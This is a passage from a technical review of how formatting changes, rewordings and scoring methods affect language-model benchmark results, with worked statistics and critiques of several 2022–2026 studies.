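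Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report that the kind of change they made hardly mattered. In their analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each setting, no setting accounted for more than about half a percent. The paraphrased template had no significant effect on any of the six benchmarks, while the noise had a significant but tiny effect on four. If different edits have interchangeable effects, a formatting test could stand in for a test with rewordings. But the analysis used average scores, which can hide flips that cancel out. Replacing the spaces and rewording the template could each flip many items, and not the same ones, without showing up in the averages.

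### Confidence as the link between skill and sensitivity

If weak skill causes both failures, it most likely does so by leaving the model nearly tied between answers. Suppose a question has two options, and a formatting edit or a paraphrase lowers the log odds of the right answer, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.95 now gives it 0.87 and still chooses it. A model that gave it 0.55 now gives it 0.31 and switches, because it started close to a tie. If formatting edits and paraphrases both cause shifts of roughly this size, both will change the model's answers on items where it was unsure, so the two failures will fall on the same items even if the edits have nothing else in common.

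Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, found the pattern this predicts. They ran multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA through 12 prompt templates and measured sensitivity on each question as the share of template pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. This score is 0 when the model is right every time or wrong every time, 0.17 when one answer in 12 is wrong and 0.41 when three are. They defined confidence as the probability of the model's top choice, averaged over the 12 templates. In all three models they examined, from 7 to 20 billion parameters, confidence fell as sensitivity rose.

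Zhuo and colleagues describe prompt sensitivity as an outward sign of the model's confidence. The two are partly linked by how they are measured, because when the top choice changes from one template to another, the leading options are often close, and close options mean a low top probability. The result also doesn't show that low confidence comes from limited skill, since a model that relied on surface form would also have low confidence on some prompts and change its answers on the same items. Nor does the experiment separate layout from wording, because the 12 templates differed in several ways at once. Some assigned the model a role, some added emotional encouragement and some specified the output.

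A model can also be confident and wrong, so the skill view needs a correction. If a model independently has probability p of getting each version of an item right, it gets exactly one of two versions right with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at one half when p is 0.5. A model that starts out very poor at a task should therefore become more sensitive as it learns, and stabilize only when it approaches mastery.

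Several results that look like exceptions fit this curve. On FinQA, a set of financial table questions in ToRR, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest performance of 14 models, 0.04, and the highest robustness, 0.63. It scored zero on most items in every format, and ToRR's measure treats such consistency as perfect robustness. The correlation between performance and robustness on FinQA is −0.11 with that model included and 0.61 without it. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Zhuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 79.8 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.4 and Llama3-70B-Instruct 70.8, yet the two better models were about twice as sensitive as Llama3-70B. The difference came from hard problems, which Llama3-70B tended to get wrong under every template and GPT-4o solved under some.

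Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question and recorded how often a model chose the same option for all six wordings. Consistency fell as accuracy rose among models of up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but rose with accuracy among larger models (0.79). Six of the smaller models had almost the same scores as one another on every benchmark, all between 22 and 27 percent. This is what would happen if each of them chose the same option number every time, whatever the question, which would also make them fully consistent on this measure.

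Nearly all the models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested scored well above chance on every benchmark, which helps explain why they found a linear relationship between skill and consistency. In that range, more skill brings more consistency, but consistency in the weakest models is not evidence of skill.

A single correct answer doesn't show mastery either, because a model with a 60 percent chance of getting an item right will often do so on one try. This matters for Haller and colleagues' finding that internal representations were fragile even on questions the model had answered correctly. The finding seemed to count against lack of knowledge as the explanation, but selecting correctly answered questions doesn't limit the sample to ones the model has mastered. Faghih and colleagues found that models often get a question right on at least one other wording after failing the original,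 which in some cases added about 30 percent of the questions to a model's total. They interpreted this as knowledge that the model has but cannot reliably retrieve. Some of the gain will be luck, since a model with a 30 percent chance on each of six wordings gets at least one right 88 percent of the time.

### Changing skill and watching sensitivity

Correlations between accuracy and consistency can't show which one causes the other, or whether something else causes both. If limited skill is the cause, raising a model's accuracy should also make it more consistent, and its sensitivity shouldn't fall much while its accuracy stays the same.

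Letting a model reason at length before it answers can raise accuracy without changing the model. When Faghih and colleagues did this with six Qwen3 models, both accuracy and consistency improved. Lunardi and colleagues tried a similar method on older models, taking a majority vote over five chains of reasoning. Accuracy typically improved by less than 3 percent, and consistency fell by about 7 percent. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) also reports that asking for step-by-step reasoning left accuracy about the same and increased sensitivity. Reasoning seems to make answers more consistent when it makes the model better at the task, which supports the skill view. But it seems to make them less consistent when it doesn't, which shows that sensitivity can rise without any loss of skill, perhaps because a longer reply gives the model more opportunities to diverge.

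Results with worked examples fit this view less well. On ARC-Challenge, Zhuo and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt barely improved the accuracy of four Qwen1.5 models but clearly lowered their sensitivity, with the first example having the largest effect. If limited skill were the whole explanation, accuracy should have risen too. An example also shows the model what kind of reply the tester wants, and sensitivity may have fallen because the models were less uncertain about that.

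Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked at the same relationship between prompts instead of models. They took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini-2.5-flash write ten variants of each. One model, Qwen-plus, answered all 132,000 prompts, and another, Grok-4-fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less variation among their 11 versions. The fitted line was

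mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation,

and it explained 70 percent of the variance in mean scores. Since the same model answered everything, differences between models can't be responsible.

This is weaker support than it looks, because the two quantities come from the same 11 scores. If all eleven answers score 90, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is zero. Changing one score to 35 lowers the mean to 85 and raises the standard deviation to about 16, so some negative slope was bound to appear. The judge also saw all 11 answers together and was told to give different scores for even subtle differences. Many variants were not paraphrases. Some buried the task in irrelevant text and others made the request deliberately vague, which can change what counts as a good answer.

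In a follow-up experiment, Xie and colleagues rewrote prompts in six areas to add technical terms and explicit directions, such as a request for a step-by-step explanation. The spread of scores fell in all six areas, and the average score rose in four. For code writing, the average rose from 77.2 to 83.2 as the standard deviation dropped from 13.0 to 7.7. In the other two areas, scores became more consistent but lower on average. The creative writing average fell from 78.9 to 72.6 while the standard deviation halved, and the average for medical questions fell by less. Xie and colleagues suggest that the added directions prevented some unusual good answers as well as bad ones.

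### What a formatting test would add

On the skill view, sensitivity to formatting does predict failure on reworded instructions, but mainly because both depend on how well the model does the task. If two models both score 94 percent on a task, the view implies that they will fail about equally often on rewordings, regardless of their results on a formatting test. The formatting test would be easy to run but mostly redundant, since developers usually know a model's accuracy before they test for robustness.

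The gpt-oss models show that equally accurate models can differ greatly in consistency, so a formatting test could detect a difference that accuracy doesn't show. The test would help only if the model that is more consistent under reformatting is also more consistent under rewording. A score pooled over 24 mixed versions can't establish that, but a partial correlation, which measures how closely two scores are related after controlling for accuracy, could. Brittlebench, another robustness benchmark, points to the opposite conclusion from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' about how much depends on the model.

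The argument is different for individual requests, because a live system has no correct answers to check against. Its operators may know that a model is right 94 percent of the time on a certain type of request, but not whether a given request is among the other 6 percent. They can, however, measure sensitivity. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* found a correlation of −0.88 between sensitivity and accuracy across models, prompts and datasets, and proposed sensitivity as a stand-in for accuracy when the right answers are unknown. In *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that individual predictions that changed under perturbation were less likely to be correct, and built a method that withholds them.

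On ten classification datasets, their method chose which answers to withhold better than two standard methods based on the model's own probabilities. If sensitivity were only another measure of low confidence, we would not expect it to do better than confidence itself. The method may have done better simply because several runs contain more information than one. A model may also be confident in an answer that depends on an incidental detail of the prompt, in which case a second layout would reveal a weakness that neither its accuracy nor its confidence shows.

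## The view that formatting and wording expose separate weaknesses

On the third view, formatting failures and wording failures have different causes, so a model can learn to ignore a doubled colon and still misread a synonym. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) argue against treating two kinds of failure as one type of error. They suggest that failures after a change of layout or spelling point to brittle instruction following, while failures after a change to the order or labels of the answer options point to a preference for certain positions or symbols.

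Much of the evidence for this view comes from comparing how often different edits change a model's answers. Two such studies from 2026 had conflicting results on whether reformatting or rewording does more harm.

### Seven kinds of change on multiple-choice questions

Kamal and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on six datasets. MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench-Easy, a test of cultural knowledge, have right answers. The Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey ask for opinions. Every prompt told the model to choose one labelled option, and random sampling was off. For each item i and each kind of change, consistency is the share of versions that received the most common answer:

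Cᵢ = max over y of nᵢ(y) / Nᵢ,

where nᵢ(y) is the number of versions answered y and Nᵢ is the number of versions. If five versions get the answers B, B, B, C and A, consistency is 0.6.

| Kind of change | Objective questions | Opinion questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.407 |
| Labels of the options (such as 1 for A) | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.799 |
| Format (separators, spacing, casing) | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.808 |
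| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.913 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.927 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.936 |

On objective questions, 12.7 percent of answers differed from the majority under formatting edits and 6.2 percent under paraphrase. Both figures were higher on opinion questions, but formatting still caused about twice as much disagreement as paraphrase.

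The paraphrases were a mild test, however. Kamal and colleagues describe them as rewrites of the instruction, which in this study only told the model to pick an option. A model could handle any wording of that instruction and still do worse when the question itself is reworded. The measure also depends on the number of versions. A model that picks at random among four options would average 0.63 with two versions and 0.53 with four, so its answers look steadier under a kind of change with fewer versions. Kamal and colleagues do not report the number of versions for each kind.

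### The low score for option order

Reordering the options is neither a formatting edit nor a paraphrase. The consistency of 0.485 on objective questions looks low for competent models, possibly because the study compared answer letters instead of the options they stood for.

Suppose the right option starts as A. It becomes D when the list is reversed, B when every option moves down one place, and B again when the first two options swap. A model that always finds the right option replies A, D, B and B. Its consistency is 1 if the tester compares the content of the chosen options, but 0.5 if the tester compares their letters. The letter-based score is also 0.5 if the right option starts as B, C or D. A model that ignored the question and always replied A would get a letter-based score of 1.

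Kamal and colleagues say they translated substituted labels back to the original letters, but for reordered options they say only that they tracked the correct answer. If they compared the content of the chosen options, average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy, because the most common answer to an item is at least as frequent as the right one. A consistency of 0.485 would then mean that the models got at most 48.5 percent of the reordered objective questions right. That is unlikely, since models from two of the same families scored 75 to 90 percent on ARC in its original form in Navarro Carranza's test.

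A comparison by letter is therefore the more likely explanation, though the paper doesn't report accuracy or exact model versions, which would help settle the question. The finding that option order does the most harm should carry little weight until someone checks how the answers were compared.

### What the interaction between model and edit shows

To test whether models differ in which edits affect them, Kamal and colleagues used a regression that allows for repeated versions of each item. Leaving out the terms for datasets, it has the form

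log odds of matching the majority answer = μ + αₘ + βₖ + γₘₖ.

Here αₘ is the overall steadiness of model m, βₖ is the overall effect of edit type k, and γₘₖ is the interaction, any extra effect of that edit on that model. If every γₘₖ were zero, each edit would shift the log odds by the same amount for every model. The test of the interaction gave a chi-squared of 616.7 with (4 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 18 degrees of freedom. Without an interaction, a value near 18 would be typical.

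The test can't establish Kamal and colleagues' conclusion that robustness is not a single trait of a model. Suppose models differ only in general fragility, θₘ, and the log odds are cₖ − λₖθₘ. If formatting edits have a larger λ than paraphrases, greater fragility will lower the log odds more under formatting edits, and the interaction will be significant. For example, one model might change 5 percent of its answers under reformatting and 4 percent under rewording, while another changes 40 and 14 percent. The gap between the two edits is much wider for the second model, but that model is also more fragile under both.

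The interaction is evidence against the suggestion by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues that different edits are largely interchangeable. It less clearly shows a difference between formatting and wording, because the test covers all seven kinds of change, including option order, where Qwen was generally steadier than the other three models. That one contrast, whose scoring is doubtful, could account for much of the result. A test restricted to formatting and paraphrase would be more relevant, but Kamal and colleagues do not report one. Their results by dataset also contain an error, since the figures that should combine all four models are identical to those for Gemma alone.

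### The opposite result in multi-step reasoning

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, found that rewording changes answers more often than changes of presentation do. They ran ten models from seven families on GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The models used either chain of thought, writing out their reasoning, or ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions such as searches. Each combination of model, benchmark and method, called a cell, covered 20 to 50 questions. Eight more cells used different writers for the altered questions, for a total of 68.

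Zhang and Guo's framework, AgentDiff, has two groups of edits. Edits in the first group paraphrase the whole question or replace words with synonyms. Those in the second, which they call presentation edits, reorder words or clauses, change spacing and casing, or add irrelevant text. For each edit, they recorded how often the final answer differed from the answer to the original question. They then subtracted the second group's average rate from the first group's.

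A paraphrase usually alters more text than a spacing change, so Zhang and Guo also compared edits of similar size. They measured size by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. In each cell, they sorted the altered questions into ten bins by edit distance and kept equal numbers from the two groups in each bin. The gap was 18.9 percentage points before matching and 19.7 after, and it was positive in 64 of the 68 cells. It stayed between 18.9 and 20.9 points when they matched on other measures, including one based on similarity of meaning.

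This result is less informative about formatting than it seems. Formatting edits were very small, with an average distance of 0.078, compared with 0.257 for synonyms and 0.480 for paraphrases. Few rewordings were that small, so matching by distance must have discarded many of the formatting edits. The 19.7-point gap probably comes more from comparing rewordings with irrelevant text and reordered clauses, which aren't formatting edits in the sense used here.

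The gap also varied widely between models. It averaged 11.1 points over the 48 cells with models from outside the Qwen family, so the 20 Qwen cells averaged about 40. Gemma2-9B had a gap of only 2.9 points. Zhang and Guo then tested a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 200 questions per cell, and the average gap was 0.84 points. On GSM8K with chain of thought, this model changed 9.2 percent of its answers after rewording and 11.3 percent after presentation edits, the reverse of the main result. It was highly accurate and rarely changed its answers after either kind of edit, as the skill view would predict.

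There was no gap in the expected direction on hard mathematics or with weak models. In a separate analysis of 28 cells, the 16 that involved MATH or a weak model averaged −1.6 points, and only four were positive. The other 12 averaged +13.0, and ten were positive. In total, 14 cells had no positive gap, but under the main result there can be at most four such cells among all 68. One of the paper's regressions also conflicts with the main result. Its coefficients can't give a predicted gap above about 13 points for any cell, even one with perfect accuracy. The predictions of such a regression must average to the mean of its data, so that mean can't be above about 13 points either. These analyses seem to use different data from the main result, so the 19.7-point figure needs an independent check.

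### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers reworded. Kamal and colleagues reworded a short instruction for choosing an option, whereas Zhang and Guo reworded whole problems. In a mathematics problem, almost any phrase can affect the answer, and a small misreading can carry through the calculation.

Zhang and Guo compared each step of Qwen2.5-14B's reasoning on the original question with the same step on the altered one. The first step was about equally similar after rewordings and presentation edits, but from the second step on, similarity was 5.6 to 10.5 points lower after rewordings than after presentation edits. They interpret this as hidden corruption of the reasoning. But a model that repeats words from the question will write different steps when those words change, even if its logic is the same. The gap in final answers was also only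 0.84 points, so most of the difference in reasoning can't have mattered much. Zhang and Guo also withdrew two earlier claims, that models diverge sooner after rewordings and correct themselves less often, because neither held up on this model.

The quality of the paraphrases may matter more. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote most of AgentDiff's altered questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked whether their meaning had stayed the same. If a paraphrase drops "each" from a problem about the total number of pens in four boxes that hold six pens each, the answer may change from 24 to 6, and a model that solves both versions correctly then counts as inconsistent. If a tenth of the accepted paraphrases changed the correct answer, a flawless model would show a ten-point gap.

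Matching by edit distance doesn't remove this problem, because deleting "each" is a tiny edit. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a software tool for altering prompts, measured how often different edits preserve meaning. A 70-billion-parameter model judged that formatting edits always did, while edits to individual words, such as typos and synonyms, did 74 percent of the time. Edit distance had a correlation of −0.37 with preserved meaning. A measure based on sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.57. Zhang and Guo also used sentence embeddings to match on meaning, so they probably removed some flawed paraphrases but not all.

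They also tried other writers and another judge. On eight cells, the ranking of the gaps was similar when a larger Qwen model wrote the edits (a rank correlation of 0.71) but not when MiMo-v2.5-Pro, a model from another company, wrote them (0.14). When MiMo instead judged a sample of 1,486 cases, it agreed moderately with the original judge (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With MiMo as judge, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 cells, only slightly more than the 18 expected by chance. The samples are small, at about 41 cases per cell, but they suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on which models write and check the edits. Navarro Carranza likewise notes that a test with model-written paraphrases measures the writer and the answerer together.

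The two studies also measure change differently. Suppose a model answers B to the original question and A to all four altered versions. Kamal and colleagues' formula, applied to all five answers, gives a consistency of 0.8 because four agree. AgentDiff compares each altered version's answer with the original and counts four changes out of four. If the model instead answers B to only one altered version and A to everything else, consistency is still 0.8, but AgentDiff counts one change out of four. Effect sizes are therefore not comparable between the studies, although this difference alone is unlikely to reverse which edit does more harm.

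### Template and wording effects by type of task

Older evidence also suggests that the type of task matters. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compared formatting and rewording on both multiple-choice and open-ended requests. Their measure asks how much the probability of a reply changes when a different version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. For N versions x₁ to x_N of a prompt, with replies y₁ to y_N, it is

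ψ = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) |log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|,

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in reply yⱼ. Take two versions with one-token replies. The first gives B, with a probability of 0.8 that falls to 0.4 under the second version. The second gives C, with a probability of 0.5 that falls to 0.1 under the first. The two logarithms are 0.69 and 1.61 in size, so ψ is their average, 1.15. The score can be above zero even when all the replies are identical, because the model may have been more confident under one version than another. It does not depend on whether a reply is right.

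Chatterjee and colleagues tested four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. For each prompt, they used 20 templates built with Sclar and colleagues' method, 20 paraphrases by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 20 versions with spelling errors. On MMLU, templates had a larger effect than paraphrases on all eight models. For the base version of Llama-2-7B, templates scored 1.12 and paraphrases 0.16, which means the probability per token typically changed by factors of about 3.1 and 1.2. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, paraphrases had the larger effect on seven of the eight models. For the tuned version of Llama-2-7B, paraphrases scored 0.66 and templates 0.16.

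This fits the disagreement between Kamal and colleagues, who used multiple choice, and Zhang and Guo, who mostly used problems with free-form answers. Sanghvi's student project on newer models, *Evaluating Prompt Brittleness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, offers some further support. Sanghvi reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite depended heavily on the form of the prompt in reasoning tasks, while retrieval from Wikipedia held up under every change except paraphrasing.

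A larger effect on open-ended requests isn't necessarily a larger failure, because a paraphrase can lead a model to word an equally good reply differently, and POSIX counts that as sensitivity.

The stronger evidence for separate weaknesses in this study comes from the effects of further training. Instruction tuning raised sensitivity to paraphrase on Alpaca in all four pairs of models, while sensitivity to templates fell in three and stayed the same in the fourth. Chatterjee and colleagues also fine-tuned the base Llama-2-7B on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. On MMLU, the model's sensitivity to templates fell from 1.12 to 0.23, but its sensitivity to paraphrase stayed at 0.16. With Mistral-7B, sensitivity to templates fell from 1.22 to 0.67, while sensitivity to paraphrase rose from 0.11 to 0.19. The researchers suggest that FLAN helped with templates because it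 contains many multiple-choice questions in varied layouts.

The paraphrase score could have fallen further, because adding one worked example to the prompt lowered it from 0.16 to 0.035 on the base Llama-2-7B. The same example cut the template score by about half, whereas training on FLAN reduced only one of the two scores. This suggests that the two kinds of sensitivity have partly separate causes, although the evidence comes from small models from 2023 and 2024.

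### Average harm and correlation across models

A formatting test could predict which models fail on rewordings, regardless of whether formatting or wording changes do more harm on average. The table below gives invented results for four models. The two right-hand columns show alternative outcomes of a rewording test.

| Model | Answers changed by reformatting (%) | Answers changed by rewording, outcome 1 (%) | Answers changed by rewording, outcome 2 (%) |
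|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 32 | 12 | 3 |
| Average | 19 | 7 | 7 |

In both outcomes, reformatting changes 19 percent of answers on average and rewording changes 7 percent. In outcome 1, the correlation between the two tests is 0.99, so the formatting test ranks the models correctly for rewordings. In outcome 2, the correlation is −0.92, and a buyer who relied on the formatting test would choose the worst model for rewordings. A correlation depends on how far each model is from the average of each test, not on the averages. The dispute between Kamal and colleagues and Zhang and Guo is about average rates, so settling it wouldn't show which outcome is closer to the truth.

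A rough calculation from the scores Chatterjee and colleagues published for eight models gives a correlation between sensitivity to templates and sensitivity to paraphrases of about 0.4 on MMLU and −0.2 on Alpaca. Without the two OLMo models, the MMLU correlation is also about −0.2. With only eight models, the 95 percent intervals run from roughly −0.4 to 0.9 on MMLU and from −0.8 to 0.6 on Alpaca, and even these are too narrow because the models are four pairs with shared origins. The data are therefore compatible with either a strong positive correlation or no correlation.

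## The view that much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Most of the results above depend on a scorer, which is the rule, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. According to the fourth view, changing a prompt's layout or wording often changes only how the model expresses its answer, not the answer itself. A rigid scorer then marks the answer wrong, and this counts as sensitivity.

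### How a scorer can reject a correct answer

In exact matching, a program extracts an answer from the model's reply, usually by searching for a pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a letter, and compares it with the correct answer. In the other common method, comparing option probabilities, the tester gives the model the prompt, looks up the probability of each option label as the next token, and takes the most probable label as the model's answer. This takes little compute and always produces an answer, but it leaves out everything the model would have written after the first token.

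Suppose the question is which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the options are A (oxygen), B (carbon dioxide), C (nitrogen) and D (helium). The replies and probabilities below are invented.

| Prompt ends with | Model's reply | Exact match with "B" | Label probabilities | Most probable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | B | right | A 0.04, B 0.90, C 0.02, D 0.01 | B, right |
| "Your response:" | Plants take in carbon dioxide, so it's the second option. | wrong | A 0.008, B 0.006, C 0.001, D 0.001 | A, wrong |

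Under the second prompt, the model is about to write a sentence, so nearly all the probability goes to words like "Plants". "A" gets more probability than "B" only because "A" is also a word that can begin a sentence. Both scorers record a flip from right to wrong, although the model chose carbon dioxide both times.

Scorers that give partial credit make smaller errors of the same kind. F1, for example, measures word overlap by combining the share of the reply's words found in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words found in the reply. If the correct answer is "50 years", the reply "Fifty years" gets only 0.5.

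These errors can be large. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that one model's replies scored 0.3 percent when they had to equal the correct answer and 80.0 percent when the same replies only had to begin with it. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models on 15 tasks, telling them to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. To measure scoring errors, they compared a pattern-based scorer with labels from a large language model. Human annotators agreed with those labels 97.5 percent of the time.

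The pattern-based scorer underestimated Llama-3 70B by 30.4 points on mathematics, and 29.0 of those points came from replies it couldn't parse. It underestimated Gemma-3 27B by 28.7 points on questions about a passage, where it could parse the replies but failed to match them to the correct answers, often because they were too wordy. On multiple-choice questions, it underestimated Llama-3 8B by 23.3 points and Llama-3 70B by only 1.1, so a scoring error can look like a difference in ability between two models of the same family. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues didn't compare these errors across reworded prompts, so their results don't show how much prompt sensitivity the errors create.

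### Replacing the scorer with a language model

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompt sensitivity would disappear with a different scorer. They used four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six benchmarks were multiple choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA (elementary science) and GPQA Diamond. The others asked for free-form answers: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH and SimpleQA.

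Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates. Conventional scoring used option probabilities for multiple choice, word overlap for NarrativeQA and a rule-based comparison for MATH. The alternative was to give Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and have it judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

When Hua and colleagues scored Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge using option probabilities, its accuracy across templates ranged from 25 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a judged range of 17 points, but the range was probably 1.7, since twelve scores with a range of 17 would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.) Two of the other three open models also varied much more under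 option probabilities, but Qwen-2 did not.

Older models showed the same pattern, so the improvement doesn't depend on recent training. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 37 to 56 percent.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. For each pair of templates they computed Spearman's rank correlation,

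ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 when the orders are identical. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.8. The table gives averages over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scorer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
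| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 proprietary | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | all 7 | none available | 0.81 |

With all seven models, the judged figures for the three multiple-choice benchmarks rise to between 0.90 and 0.95. But adding much stronger models makes any ranking more stable, so comparing the same four models is fairer. The order of those four on GPQA still often changed from one template to another.

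The biggest improvements are on multiple-choice questions, where switching to the judge changed two things. The judge was more flexible about wording, and it scored the full reply instead of relying on the probability of the first token. So these results are stronger evidence against option probabilities than against exact matching. On MATH, the conventional scorer simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and it was as stable as the judge. A well-designed program can apparently avoid sensitivity caused by scoring without using a language model.

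### Whether the judge hides real differences

One objection is that a lenient judge could make a model look stable by accepting wrong answers. If true accuracy is a and the judge accepts a share e of the wrong answers, measured accuracy is a + e(1 − a). The measured gap between two templates is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − e, because the worse template has more wrong answers for the judge to accept. The concern is reasonable, since *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work that found such judges tend to be lenient.

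But leniency can't explain the result for Gemma-2. If its true accuracy under the worst template had been 25 percent, the judge would have had to accept 87 percent of the wrong answers to produce a score of 90. Hua and colleagues checked the judge against three students, who each marked replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, giving 10,800 labels. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the students' majority vote was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge, where the replies came from Gemma-2, and 0.92 across all six benchmarks. Agreement was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students also agreed less with one another there.

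A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge, with one exception. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so a judge can add variation as well as remove it.

Bellibatlu and colleagues studied this problem in *JudgeSense* by rewording the judge's own instructions. Across 25 judges, after subtracting rerun noise, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points when the task was to decide whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when it was to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it was given a correct answer to compare with, which the *JudgeSense* judges were not. Hua and colleagues also used the same judging prompt for every template on a benchmark. The *JudgeSense* results are a bigger concern for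 open-ended requests, where there may be no single correct answer to give the judge.

Some sensitivity also remains when people score the answers. Only 73 percent of questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The figure was 86 percent on ARC-Challenge and 52 percent on GPQA. So although Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, 7 of the 50 questions switched between right and wrong at least once. Hua and colleagues describe these rates as high, and twelve templates do give a model many chances to be inconsistent. But because people marked the answers and the models always chose the most probable next token, which should keep variation between reruns low, most of these changes must come from the models. In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues likewise report that formatting changes disturb models' internal representations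 and lead to different predictions. They found inconsistent answers even in GPT-4o.

The study supports the scoring view for average accuracy, but much less for individual items. It also provides little evidence about reworded questions, because the questions never changed. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of reply together, while the MATH templates mostly changed headings and line breaks. Hua and colleagues didn't compare the effects of layout with those of wording.

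### Rewordings that turn a label into prose

A judge can recover a correct answer from a sentence, but that sentence may break an instruction to answer in a single word. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, studied whether models still follow such instructions when the prompt is reworded. They took 150 queries across four task types and wrote five variants of each, changing the vocabulary or grammar or expanding on the meaning. They ran all 900 prompts, including the originals, on five compact models with random sampling off.

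Many variants led the models to reply in conversational prose when the task called for a bare label or choice. Liu and Meng searched each reply for the correct label as a whole word and found it in only about 22 percent of replies to variants of these closed-form prompts. They describe the other 78 percent as having drifted outside the allowed answers. This leaves no separate category for replies that gave an allowed but wrong label, so the 78 percent probably includes some ordinary errors.

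A reply written in prose can pass this test if it contains the label, as "The review is negative" does. It fails if it never uses the label, as in "The writer is unhappy that the kettle broke so soon," even though a person would easily read that as negative. The 22 percent figure is based on labels, so it doesn't show how many of the other replies were right in substance. Judging their content could remove anything from none to all of the apparent error. In Hua and colleagues' test of Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching to a judge removed about 30 percent of the apparent error, but the judge replaced a different scorer and the prompts were different.

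Liu and Meng also found that the structure of the task predicted this loss of form better than the choice of model. If that holds more widely, rigid scoring could make the same tasks look fragile under both formatting edits and paraphrases, even if the model's answers were stable. They tested five compact models, which is too few to rule out large differences between models in general.

### One event counted twice

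Whether a prose reply is a failure depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose the kettle prompt from the beginning of the report also says "Reply with one word, positive or negative." Four replies are possible in principle.

| Reply | Content | Required form | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | right | kept | right |
| positive | wrong | kept | wrong |
| The writer is unhappy that the kettle broke so soon. | right | lost | wrong |
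| The writer seems pleased with the kettle. | wrong | lost | wrong |

If the test measures whether the model understands reviews, the third reply is correct and exact matching scores it wrongly. But the user asked for one word, so the reply is a real failure in a test of instruction following. A program that expects one word would crash or discard the reply, even if it was sensible.

This can produce a correlation between formatting sensitivity and failure on reworded instructions even if the model's underlying answers never change. Let c be the share of items whose content the model gets right, and u the share of replies that lose the required form. If the two are independent, accuracy under exact matching is

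(1 − u) × c.

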